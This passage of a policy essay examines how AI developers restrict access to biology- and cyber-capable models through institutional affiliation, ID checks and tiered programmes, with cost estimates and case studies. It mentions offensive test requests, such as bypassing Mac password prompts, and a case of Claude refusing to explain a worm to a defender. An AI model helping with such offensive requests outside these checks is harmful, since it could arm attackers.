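5. By approving one institution, a developer vets many users at once.

The conclusion is that membership of an institution is good evidence that a person can be trusted.

The argument for requiring an affiliation is strongest in biology. A developer can read everything a customer types into a hosted model, but it can't see what she then does in a laboratory, and her employer often can. In cybersecurity, most of the work happens on a computer, which may be one reason Anthropic accepts some individuals for its lowest cyber tier.

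### How developers grant biological access

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, on 16 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers, and reports that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. At first, only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States could use the model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that by 5 June eligible organisations anywhere could apply, and those without an Enterprise account could use an OpenAI-managed workspace. When the model left its research preview on 11 September, OpenAI had dropped the national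 limit but still required customers to be organisations.

OpenAI's *Request access* form requires an organisation to show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, and that it has a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The organisation must also show that it gives access only to people with an approved need and withdraws it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form goes through a government ID check, so OpenAI can already verify an individual's identity. All the other requirements concern the organisation.

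OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how to apply for access. Companies and other institutions apply under a business agreement. A laboratory at a US university applies through its lead researcher, or through the university if it already has an Enterprise agreement. People without an organisation can't apply. A university outside the US can apply as an institution, but its laboratories can't use the academic plan, which includes free seats. Approved customers get one of two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations.

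Scientists who need only OpenAI's ordinary models, with fewer refusals on biological subjects, face much the same rule. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an older scheme, open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers with beneficial aims, and those it does not admit still face that friction.

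Anthropic's counterpart is its Life Sciences Verification Program. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced a biology access programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biological capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, and said it expected to open enrolment for scientists soon. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of academic access by a chemist at Yeshiva University, describes Anthropic's specialised access as being for eligible life-science organisations. Lavinda codes the programme's public terms as offering standard grants of 365 days and high-risk grants of about 182 days, which means Anthropic reviews the riskiest users about twice as often. She codes responsibility for use as shared between the parties.

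### What an institution adds

Liability is the most concrete thing an institution offers. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted biology access, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over a use that broke the terms. A drug company is more able to pay those costs than an individual who signs the same clause. Institutions also have a lot to lose. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a US policy of July 2026 under which violations in federally funded life-science research can lead to an institution losing its funding, being ineligible for more for up to five years, and possibly facing a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

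However, no university could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability matters mainly for moderate harms, while the main reason to restrict a biology model is to prevent extreme ones. OpenAI doesn't treat payment as essential either. Its terms exempt government bodies that cannot legally give such an indemnity, and those bodies can still join. That is sensible, since a public health laboratory is a good customer whether or not it can sign, but it means OpenAI accepts some users without this protection, as long as they belong to an institution.

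The same federal policy provides the best support for the premise about supervision. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must assess all their proposed and current life-science research for the listed dangers, name a responsible official and train their researchers every year. In August the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed strengthening institutional biosafety committees and extending its rules to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). A person working at home has no such assessments, official, training or committee.

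A biosafety committee may see little of how a scientist uses AI. VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* record a February 2026 meeting at which a hospital biosafety committee agreed, in 24 minutes, to approve most projects for three years at a time and those that need dual-use screening for one year. That timetable is reasonable for laboratory protocols, which change slowly, but a biologist can ask a model a hundred questions in an afternoon. The developer can log all of them, while the committee would not normally see any. The federal duties also fall on institutions that take federal money, so a privately financed company may have no such committee and still satisfy a rule that requires only an affiliation.

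The premise about security is true of well-run organisations. They have staff who manage accounts, spot intrusions and cut off people who leave, while someone working alone may not notice for weeks that a thief is using her login. But a large organisation has many more accounts to steal and more ways to misconfigure them. OpenAI warns in its instructions for GPT-Rosalind that a user can still get a permission from one role after it is switched off in another, so an administrator might wrongly believe she has removed someone's access to the model. A hospital with 300 users may be more or less safe than one careful person with a hardware key, depending on how well the hospital is run.

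The discipline an employer provides is harder to replace. An employer can suspend a scientist, take away her keys and end her career, and colleagues may report her before she does any damage. A developer can only close her account or call the police. OpenAI tries to draw on employers' discipline by requiring customers to have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These terms are useful, and the attention to insiders also shows that OpenAI does not take membership as proof of good character.

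The 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known case of suspected misuse by an insider. In September and October of that year someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The US Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and there are serious doubts about part of it. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the FBI's scientific evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's charge, but judged that the science alone could not establish where they came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,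 faulted how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and dealt with statistical uncertainty.

If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, affiliation failed in the kind of case it is supposed to prevent. The laboratory gave him the spores, the equipment and the expertise, and about 20 years of employment did not deter him. If the department was wrong, the letters are not evidence for or against affiliation. Whether or not he was guilty, a panel of behavioural experts, whose report became public in 2011, concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from his security clearance, and that the Army could have learned of it from records it could have obtained. So the institution could have vetted him properly and did not. One case can't show how often affiliation fails, and most insiders at such laboratories have plainly never carried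 out an attack.

A developer can save time by approving one institution instead of vetting each user. If a careful review takes three hours, it works out at about seven minutes per member for a laboratory of 25, and a company opening thousands of places could hardly interview everybody. But the saving is worthwhile only if the institution has checked its members for the qualities that matter to the developer. A university appoints a doctoral student because she is good at chemistry, which does not show that she can be trusted with a restricted model. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, because it warns that a university email address does not extend an approval to every department or laboratory.

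Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Liability, supervision, security and discipline may deter a dishonest member or limit the damage she does, but only vetting provides evidence about whether a member is honest. The premises support a weaker conclusion, that members of a well-run institution are under more control than other people. A developer that relies on this has to find out how much control a particular institution exercises, as OpenAI tries to do with its form, and consider whether the developer could exercise some of that control itself.

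### Two older regimes

Regulators have previously had to decide whether outsiders need an institutional affiliation to use something sensitive. Two of their schemes, one European and one American, give institutions very different roles.

Article 40 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify, then sends the request to the platform. They must be affiliated with a research organisation, which the Act, following an earlier EU copyright directive, defines as a university, research institute or similar body that works on a not-for-profit basis, reinvests its profits in research or has a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. They must also be independent of commercial interests,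 disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, request only what the project needs, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

Nearly all of these duties fall on the researcher. Article 40 requires little of the institution except that it be the right kind of body. The affiliation condition therefore excludes freelance journalists, self-employed researchers and analysts at ordinary companies, even if they could meet every other condition. It does not require the researcher to be an employee, so an honorary post might be enough.

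The same article has a less strict rule for data that anyone can see on a platform. Under paragraph 12, platforms must give access to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and need it for their project. These researchers need not belong to a research organisation. The EU legislators evidently thought affiliation worth requiring for confidential data but not for public data, even though a researcher who collects public posts in bulk can learn a good deal about the people who wrote them. A developer could similarly require affiliation only for access to the most dangerous capabilities.

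The American scheme controls access to human genetic data. Participants in medical studies often allow other scientists to reuse their genetic records, and NIH keeps many of these in a controlled-access database called dbGaP. Here the applicant's institution is a party to the agreement. Under NIH's data-sharing policy and application rules, the lead applicant must be a permanent employee at the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. An official with authority to bind the institution co-signs the request, which also names a senior member of its IT staff. A committee of government staff then decides whether the proposed use fits what the participants agreed to. Approved users must report a data breach within 24 hours, the same limit OpenAI sets. Since January 2025 they have also had to attest that the systems holding the data meet a federal security standard.

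These rules exclude many more people than the European ones. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher can't apply in her own name and can work with the data only under a senior scientist. Retired and self-employed geneticists can't apply at all, and neither can scientists at small colleges with nobody to do the paperwork. Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in countries that the US government considers a concern, including China and Russia.

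OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind resemble NIH's much more than the EU's, because they make the institution a guarantor. NIH has reason to require a guarantor, because its users have traditionally downloaded the data, and the safety of each copy depends on their computers. Participants can't change their genomes after a leak. This reason mostly doesn't apply to OpenAI, which hosts the model and sends customers only answers. Some of those answers could be dangerous in themselves, so customers' own security still matters, but they have much less to protect.

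### The authorization gap

So far the problem has been that some people lack an affiliation, but Lavinda's study is mainly about people who have one. She uses the term "authorization gap" for the gap between a researcher being awarded access and her institution permitting the work she wants to do with it.

On 19 September 2026 she recorded the public terms of 15 routes by which academic and nonprofit researchers could get AI models or computing power. Ten met her criteria: six run by AI developers, one by a US public agency, and three by universities or a consortium. She excluded two offers of general cloud credits because their pages did not mention AI, and three programmes because their deadlines had passed. The ten programmes were then coded in two separate model-assisted passes, using the same ten questions for each programme. Neither pass had access to the other's answers.

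Lavinda had expected to find many hidden institutional prerequisites, steps that a researcher could not complete alone and that the eligibility rules did not mention. She found only three across the ten programmes and reports that her hypothesis failed. Nine of the ten stated at least one eligibility condition. Five had a hard filter on the type of institution, which presumably excludes anyone without an institution, and the other five had no such filter.

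The terms gave much less detail about what happens after an award. Six programmes did not state how long access lasts. Seven reported no measure of use or results, so they may not know whether anyone used the awards. Five or seven, depending on the pass, did not assign responsibility for how people used the access. This weakens the argument from liability, because a developer that wants an institution involved so that someone is answerable should at least specify who that is.

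Her most striking result is that eight programmes in the first pass, and nine in the second, offered no clear route from award to intended use without further action by the institution. These counts include every case that the terms left uncertain, so they do not mean that eight or nine programmes put up a barrier. In her supplementary data, the first pass has one definite barrier, one possible barrier and six unclear cases. The second has no definite barriers, five possible ones and four unclear cases.

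The two passes also often disagreed. Lavinda measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 1 for the institution filter and for the length of access, but only 0.275 for the route from award to use, where the passes agreed on five of ten programmes. It was 0.355 for responsibility and 0.231 for the number of eligibility conditions, which was 54 in one pass and 37 in the other. The finding on the institution filter is therefore fairly solid, although high agreement does not prove accuracy, because two model-assisted readings can make the same mistake. The missing route is better read as a sign that the terms are vague.

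Nine of the ten programmes give out credits, seats or computing time, mostly to make access cheaper to things that other people can buy. The tenth, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, is meant to loosen restrictions. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about restricted models, though a university would probably take longer to approve a model with dangerous biological capabilities than an ordinary subscription.

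Lavinda also describes a case in which she was the lead researcher. She had been awarded a workspace with 25 places under a plan for scientific teams. The terms she cites are those of the plan in Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), which offered 10,000 free or discounted places for a year and let a verified lead researcher add members of her laboratory. But university policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with published literature and other unrestricted material, and what approval they would need. She received an automatic ticket, but when her observation period ended eighteen days later, the university had not made a decision, requested documents or named anyone responsible. It still had not replied when she published the paper.

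This is a single case, chosen and reported by the person it happened to, and the date of her request rests on her own account. She says that the university did not refuse and that nobody necessarily acted improperly. Eighteen days is not very long for university administration, though it is about 5% of a one-year award. The case does show how the gap can arise, because the developer could count her workspace as awarded and the university could count her request as received while the students still had no permission to start. A less scrupulous colleague could have added the students on the first day, and the developer would have seen no difference.

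She proposes that access programmes publish five things:

- the share of awards that lead to any substantive use;
- the time from award to first use;
- whether the recipient's institution has cleared the work, is still considering it, or does not need to;
- whether the work is still going after a fixed period, such as 90 days;
- who is responsible for added users, limits on data and running the workspace.

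Universities should publish where to send a request, who decides, what evidence they want, which data they allow, how long an answer takes and how to take the matter further. This would not cost much. Figures on first use would be especially informative because they would show whether smaller universities that win awards get to use them as often as rich ones do.

OpenAI's process for GPT-Rosalind closes part of the gap by requiring the institution to act before anyone can start. After OpenAI approves an application, a verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms and prices and authorise activation, so a named person has explicitly approved access. That person may still not have cleared the work with the university's own reviewers, and a laboratory whose administrator does not answer email is stuck, as Lavinda was.

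An affiliation requirement therefore adds a second gatekeeper, the institution, for everyone who satisfies it. This may add real scrutiny if the institution has a working process, but otherwise it delays the researcher without making her project safer.

### What a blanket rule would cost

Some invented numbers illustrate how much an affiliation requirement must achieve to be worth having. In the earlier screening example, 20 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious. Suppose that 30% of the 9,980 legitimate applicants and half of the malicious ones have no affiliation. A rule that only members of institutions may apply would exclude 2,994 legitimate people and 10 attackers.

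These numbers favor the rule by making an unaffiliated applicant more than twice as likely to be malicious as an affiliated one (about 1 in 300 compared with 1 in 700). Even so, the rule excludes 299 honest people for every attacker it stops, and the other ten attackers can still apply because they have an employer. If each honest applicant would have produced $20,000 worth of useful work, the rule is better than admitting everyone only when the expected harm from one attacker exceeds about $6 million.

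A developer would not admit everyone, though. Suppose it already runs the check from the earlier example, which stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of honest people. That check would stop nine of the ten unaffiliated attackers. Adding the affiliation rule would stop the tenth, but it would also turn away about 2,695 honest people who would have passed the check. Their work would have been worth about $54 million, so the rule is worth adding only if one attacker would be expected to do more harm than that. That figure is not absurd for a model that could help to start an epidemic. But if the expected harm per attacker is $100 million, giving full access only to affiliated people who pass is worth about $26 million, while the earlier policy of giving filtered access to everyone who passes is worth about $116 million.

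This calculation rests on a weak assumption, that the check works equally well on people with and without institutions. Defenders of the rule will say it works less well on unaffiliated people, who have no employer to telephone. If the check caught only half of the unaffiliated attackers, the rule would stop five more attackers instead of one, and would be worth adding once the expected harm passed about $11 million. The case for requiring affiliation therefore depends more on how well a developer can check unaffiliated people by other means than on how dangerous they are.

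### A retired virologist

Consider a virologist who ran a university laboratory for 25 years, published widely on influenza, never had a finding of misconduct against her, and retired last year. She now works at home, without an employer or a laboratory. She wants to compare published virus sequences to find parts that rarely mutate, which a vaccine might target.

An independent researcher can't apply as an individual for GPT-Rosalind or OpenAI's trusted biology access, because both require an organisation. She could register a company with herself as the only employee, but she would then have to attest that it has a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. An honest applicant would probably give up. If her old university gave her an emeritus title, a former colleague might be able to add her to his laboratory's workspace. The title would make her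 eligible without anyone necessarily supervising her more closely than before.

She can still use OpenAI's free life-sciences plugin, which connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. That may be enough for much of the project, but the standard safeguards would still apply, and they would likely interfere with work on influenza sequences.

There are reasonable arguments for refusing her. She knows how to grow viruses, a task at which most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed, so a dangerous answer could help her more than them. She no longer has a biosafety committee, nearby colleagues or a career to protect. If she rented lab space, OpenAI would have no one to ask about it. The anthrax letters also support caution about experts, since on the official account a highly experienced one sent them. But he was an employee in good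 standing, so an affiliation requirement would have admitted him.

The objection about the rented bench justifies caution with the Research tier, where the newest model supports frontier biology and a developer might reasonably want someone on site. It is much weaker for Discovery. Her project consists of reading papers and analysing data, which is what OpenAI says that tier is for, and OpenAI already monitors Discovery more strictly than Research. It could check her identity and publications before granting access, and close her account if her questions moved away from vaccines. She would have been eligible through the academic plan in the year before she retired, when she had the same knowledge of viruses and also a laboratory to use it in.

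## Verifying people who have no institution

A retired virologist can't apply as an individual for OpenAI's biology models, but a security researcher with no employer can apply to use some of its general models with looser cyber filters. Anthropic runs a similar scheme. Both companies start with identity verification, which checks that an applicant is the person named in an official document.

### What an identity check establishes

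An identity check gives the developer the name of the person responsible for an account. If that person uses the model to attack somebody, the police know whom to look for, and if the developer closes the account, the person can't easily open another. This will deter some attackers, but not someone who has a stolen passport, has paid a stranger to apply, or is working for a government that protects its hackers.

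The identity check does not show a person's intentions, competence, or authority to test a particular system. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers ask a model for much the same help as criminals do. The testers have the client's permission, but a passport does not show that. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone about to repair the software or attack it.

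This ambiguity also affects people whose work is purely defensive. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain how a worm (a program that spreads itself) stole login tokens. The worm searched for Claude Code's own files, among others. Claude refused and linked to the application for Anthropic's verification programme. Explaining malware is ordinary defensive work, but the same explanation would help someone who wanted to copy the worm. If Anthropic had known the writer's name, it still could not have told which purpose he had, though it could have held him responsible more easily.

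### How OpenAI's programme works

In February OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot with an automated identity check for individuals. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate invitation-only programme.

In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding its cyber defense program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals could verify their identity on a web page, while companies had to ask an OpenAI representative to approve their team. Willison (2026) noted on his software blog that the individual check used a photo of a government ID, processed by a company called Persona. He also found the announcement hard to follow.

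People who passed got fewer refusals from OpenAI's existing models. They could then express interest in GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment companies. Companies tend to publicise their best-known customers, so the list is not evidence that individuals were failing to get in.

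In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cyber work and covers penetration testing and exploit development.

OpenAI now requires individual applicants for Blue to be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must set up at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. They then verify their identity and register the key for use with Daybreak. Completing these steps does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It has published no threshold for any of these factors, so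 applicants can't predict the result, although the April promise of objective criteria suggested they could.

### What the compliance figures measure

When OpenAI introduced the two tiers, it published the share of cyber requests its models completed. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

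OpenAI's page describes these as advanced requests from an internal test, involving chains of exploits, ways round login checks, and privilege escalation, which means gaining more control over a system than one's account allows. One published example asks for a tool that gets round the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) correctly called the requests advanced tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described them as requests that defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for flaws, which would make Blue almost worthless if it were correct.

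The figures therefore show that Blue barely helps with offensive techniques, which it was not designed for. Blue removes filters outside the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol itself is trained to refuse many offensive requests, and those refusals account for nearly all the blocking here. Red instead gives the user a differently trained model.

OpenAI wrote the test and ran it on its own products, and a model can complete a request without answering it well. OpenAI did not report how often Blue completes legitimate code reviews and malware analyses compared with the standard model, a figure that would be more useful to an individual.

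### What Blue gives an individual

The best evidence that Blue provides real access comes from Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and looks for security flaws as a hobby. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search code in which he had once found a flaw for others as bad or worse. Within two hours, the model had found one that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the software, and Debian issued a patch.

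This is also evidence for strict access controls. A photo of a driver's licence was enough to let a hobbyist find a way into other people's servers, and a different hobbyist might have sold it. Fernholz suggests that limiting access by potential bad actors may be good. But Justicz told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits, so he needed more than an ID.

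Blue has become less useful since then, at least relative to OpenAI's best models. In late November OpenAI listed looser safeguards under Blue for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra. Justicz thinks OpenAI has also recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. This is one user's impression, and it can't be confirmed from the list of models because GPT-5.6 Sol still has looser safeguards.

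kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports a benchmark on which models had to write working exploits for known flaws in common server software. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Blue refused all of them. This is what one would expect when Blue leaves Astra's safeguards unchanged, but it shows how wide the gap between the tiers has become.

The gap matters even to someone who never intends to attack anything. Maintainers receive many reports of supposed flaws, and a working demonstration helps them identify the serious ones. OpenAI's own test of vulnerability reports gives a model credit for producing a working demonstration, but OpenAI reserves developing them for Red.

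Individuals can't apply for Red. In August OpenAI wrote that both Red and Blue were open to approved individuals and organisations, but by November it was offering Red only to approved businesses, with exceptions for some individuals that nobody can request directly. Even a Red customer needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that this kind of gating protects companies that can afford compliance contracts and leaves independent maintainers to deal with the flaws that automated tools discover. This describes Red fairly but would be too harsh about Blue, which gives real access to good models for finding and repairing flaws, though its access for proving that a flaw is exploitable is close to nominal.

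### How Anthropic's programme compares

The Cyber Verification Program also has a lower tier for individuals, called Defense Access. The table compares it with Blue, based on each company's description of its programme in late November or early December.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Anthropic: Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID | Physical government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie |
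| Account | Paid plan and a physical security key | Paid plan and multi-factor login, of a phishing-resistant kind from 15 December |
| Evidence of security work | Intended use and likely benefit to other defenders | A description of the work, with public links to speed up the review |
| Most capable models with looser filters | GPT-6 Sol | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
| Target for a decision | None given | Two days |
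| After a refusal | Another attempt only if OpenAI offers one | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic is more generous with models, because every tier includes its newest ones and only the filters differ. Defense Access explicitly covers confirming that a flaw is real. But its filters stopped 46 of 50 attempts in Anthropic's test on simulated attacks, so people who need a complete exploit will often be blocked here too. Anthropic's December instructions don't require a record of reporting flaws for Defense Access, which makes the tier more accessible to beginners than Help Net Security's account of the October tiers suggested when it indicated that individuals needed one.

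The evidence for Red Team Access, the next tier, is much more specific. Anthropic lets a security firm support its application with any one of these:

- authority to issue CVE numbers, the standard public labels for known software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents
- a recent credit for a flaw with a CVE number
- a testing accreditation, such as one from the professional body CREST

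A smaller firm without any of them needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and proof of recent work. All applicants must also attest to security controls, including background checks. Individuals can't apply, even with 50 CVE credits, although a company may use a single credit as its evidence.

Anthropic has revised the programme several times since October, when it aimed to decide all applications within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand is causing delays. It has also added Mythos 5.2. In October the programme's page included a useful list of reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organisation, such as the nature of its work, military or police clients, and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand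 over access. Anthropic had removed that list by December.

### What could replace an employer's word

Neither company lets an individual qualify for the top tier, whatever evidence they have. An employer's endorsement is meant to show that a person is competent, honest and authorised, and that someone will take responsibility for any damage. There are other ways to show some of these things.

A record of responsible disclosure, which means telling maintainers about flaws privately and giving them time to make repairs before publishing anything, is good evidence of competence. It is also some evidence of honesty, since the researcher could have sold the flaws instead. But a dishonest researcher can report minor flaws and sell the serious ones. Records are also becoming easier to build, because a hobbyist with a good model can now find a severe flaw in two hours. People who already have access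 will build them fastest. Strictly requiring such a record would exclude beginners, people whose contracts forbid publication, and malware analysts, who rarely look for new flaws.

Vouching can give better evidence of honesty if the person vouching has worked with the applicant. Debian requires prospective developers to find an existing developer who will recommend them. But friends can trade recommendations, and a criminal can pay for one. An AI developer could discourage this by suspending anyone who vouched for an attacker, but then careful people would vouch only for close friends. Professional bodies mostly certify skill, which helps prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse. Relying on vouching and certification would disadvantage researchers who don't attend conferences, don't work in English, or can't afford the certification exams.

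A developer could also approve access for a single project. The researcher would name the software, the work she wants to do and an end date, and the developer could investigate requests that didn't fit. This would directly address whether she has authority to test the software. Anthropic already asks companies' own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But a dishonest applicant could forge a client's letter or use a real project as cover. Open-source software is harder to handle, because anyone may test a copy on her own computer, yet an exploit developed there could work against everyone who runs the program. Approval by project would also exclude researchers whose clients demand secrecy and delay those who follow a flaw from one program into another.

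Supervised work in a secure environment limits what a malicious user can do while she is using the model. She would log in to an offline machine that holds a copy of the software, and a reviewer would check anything she wanted to take out. She could not attack a live system from there, and neither could a thief who stole her password. But she could still memorise how an exploit works and rebuild it at home. The reviewer would also see unrepaired flaws and might misuse them. People working on confidential code could not take part, and someone would have to pay the reviewers.

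*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a commercial version of this arrangement, in which security companies use OpenAI's models on behalf of customers, with logging, human oversight and agreed limits on what they test. Customers receive the results without getting access to the model. This helps organisations that can hire one of these companies, but not a researcher who wants to investigate something herself. A university or charity could run a similar service for individuals.

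Insurance is the weakest substitute. It could pay for honest mistakes, such as a test that crashes a stranger's server, and the insurer would risk its own money on its assessment of the applicant. But liability policies generally exclude the insured's deliberate crimes, so they wouldn't pay in the case developers fear most. A dishonest applicant could also take out a policy and cancel it after getting access. An insurance requirement would exclude people who can't afford the premium or whose local insurers don't sell such policies. Neither company asks individuals for insurance.

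Finally, users could earn more permissions through good conduct. In April OpenAI said it wanted to expand access based on evidence and signals of trust. Suppose the 10,000 applicants from the earlier example, 20 of them malicious, all start with limited permissions. Each month, monitoring catches 20% of the remaining attackers and wrongly suspends 0.5% of the honest users. After six months, about five attackers and 9,684 honest users remain. The share of attackers has fallen from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,850, but 296 honest users have been wrongly suspended. If half of the attackers behave perfectly until they gain more permissions, about 13 attackers remain, or 1 in 770 users.

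Some attackers are patient enough to build a record of good conduct first. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of useful contributions. During that time other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the overworked maintainer to share control of the project. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Good conduct and apparent support from peers both failed as tests of trust, and an identity check might at least have made the attack harder. Expanding permissions gradually also delays newcomers who have an urgent flaw to investigate, and it gives attackers a reason to steal or buy trusted accounts.

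These substitutes work best together. Before giving a researcher access to the strongest cyber capabilities, a developer could verify her identity, ask for a record of her disclosures, approve her for one project, and give her a secure environment to do it in. This would cover more of the risk than an employer's name does, because it limits what she can do as well as showing who she is.

### The costs of being checked

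Honest users also give up some privacy when they verify their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the ID images and selfies, while Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data but will disclose it when the law requires. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April that some users feared other uses of their data. The risk is probably small for most people, but it is larger for a researcher in a country that prosecutes people for reporting flaws, especially if she works under a pseudonym. Anthropic wants the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person it verifies, so she may have to link her real name to her published work.

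Records of the work may be even more sensitive. A log of a successful session can contain an unrepaired flaw and instructions for exploiting it, so a developer that keeps thousands of these logs is an attractive target for thieves and intelligence agencies. Some organisations therefore have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their requests and answers, but this makes misuse much harder for the developer to spot. In April Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded these organisations from the verification programme. Anthropic now admits those that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention either. OpenAI lets customers opt out of having their Daybreak use train its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI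 opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, but opting out does not stop OpenAI from keeping records.

It is reasonable for a developer to retain some data from users without an institution, because monitoring replaces part of the supervision an employer might provide, but this retention should be limited. The developer could delete the details of a software flaw once the maintainers have repaired it, and restrict which employees can read them before then.

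Some people can't pass the check at all. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" but rejects digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, which could exclude a refugee or somebody waiting for a replacement passport. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, but it now offers some people another attempt. People who pass can still lose access if they lose a security key or if OpenAI's own process fails, as it did in August.

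### A lone flaw-finder

A hypothetical researcher in Nairobi specialises in flaws in image-processing software. She has reported 40 of them over eight years, has 15 CVE credits under a pseudonym, and lives on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for such reports. She has a valid passport but no employer. She has found what looks like a serious flaw in an open-source library used on millions of phones, and wants a model's help to build a harmless exploit that would convince the maintainers that the flaw is real.

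If OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in her region, her record won't help her get access. If it does, she could probably join Blue much as Justicz did with his driver's licence, once she has bought a security key. Her eight years of work would not get her any further, because individuals can't apply for the tier meant for developing exploits.

Anthropic offers her more. She can apply for Defense Access with its newest models, and Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so she doesn't need the extra approval required for client work. The model may be able to confirm the flaw she found. If the filters stop it from completing the exploit, she needs Red Team Access, which she can't apply for as an individual.

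An independent security researcher could register a company, open an API account in its name, and ask for her next CVE credit to go to the company. That would give her one of the forms of evidence Anthropic accepts from testing firms. She would still have to attest to the security controls, including a background check on herself, and Anthropic might still refuse her. But if Anthropic approved her, it would be trusting the same person it would not accept as an individual, so the requirement to be an organisation would mostly test whether she can do the paperwork.

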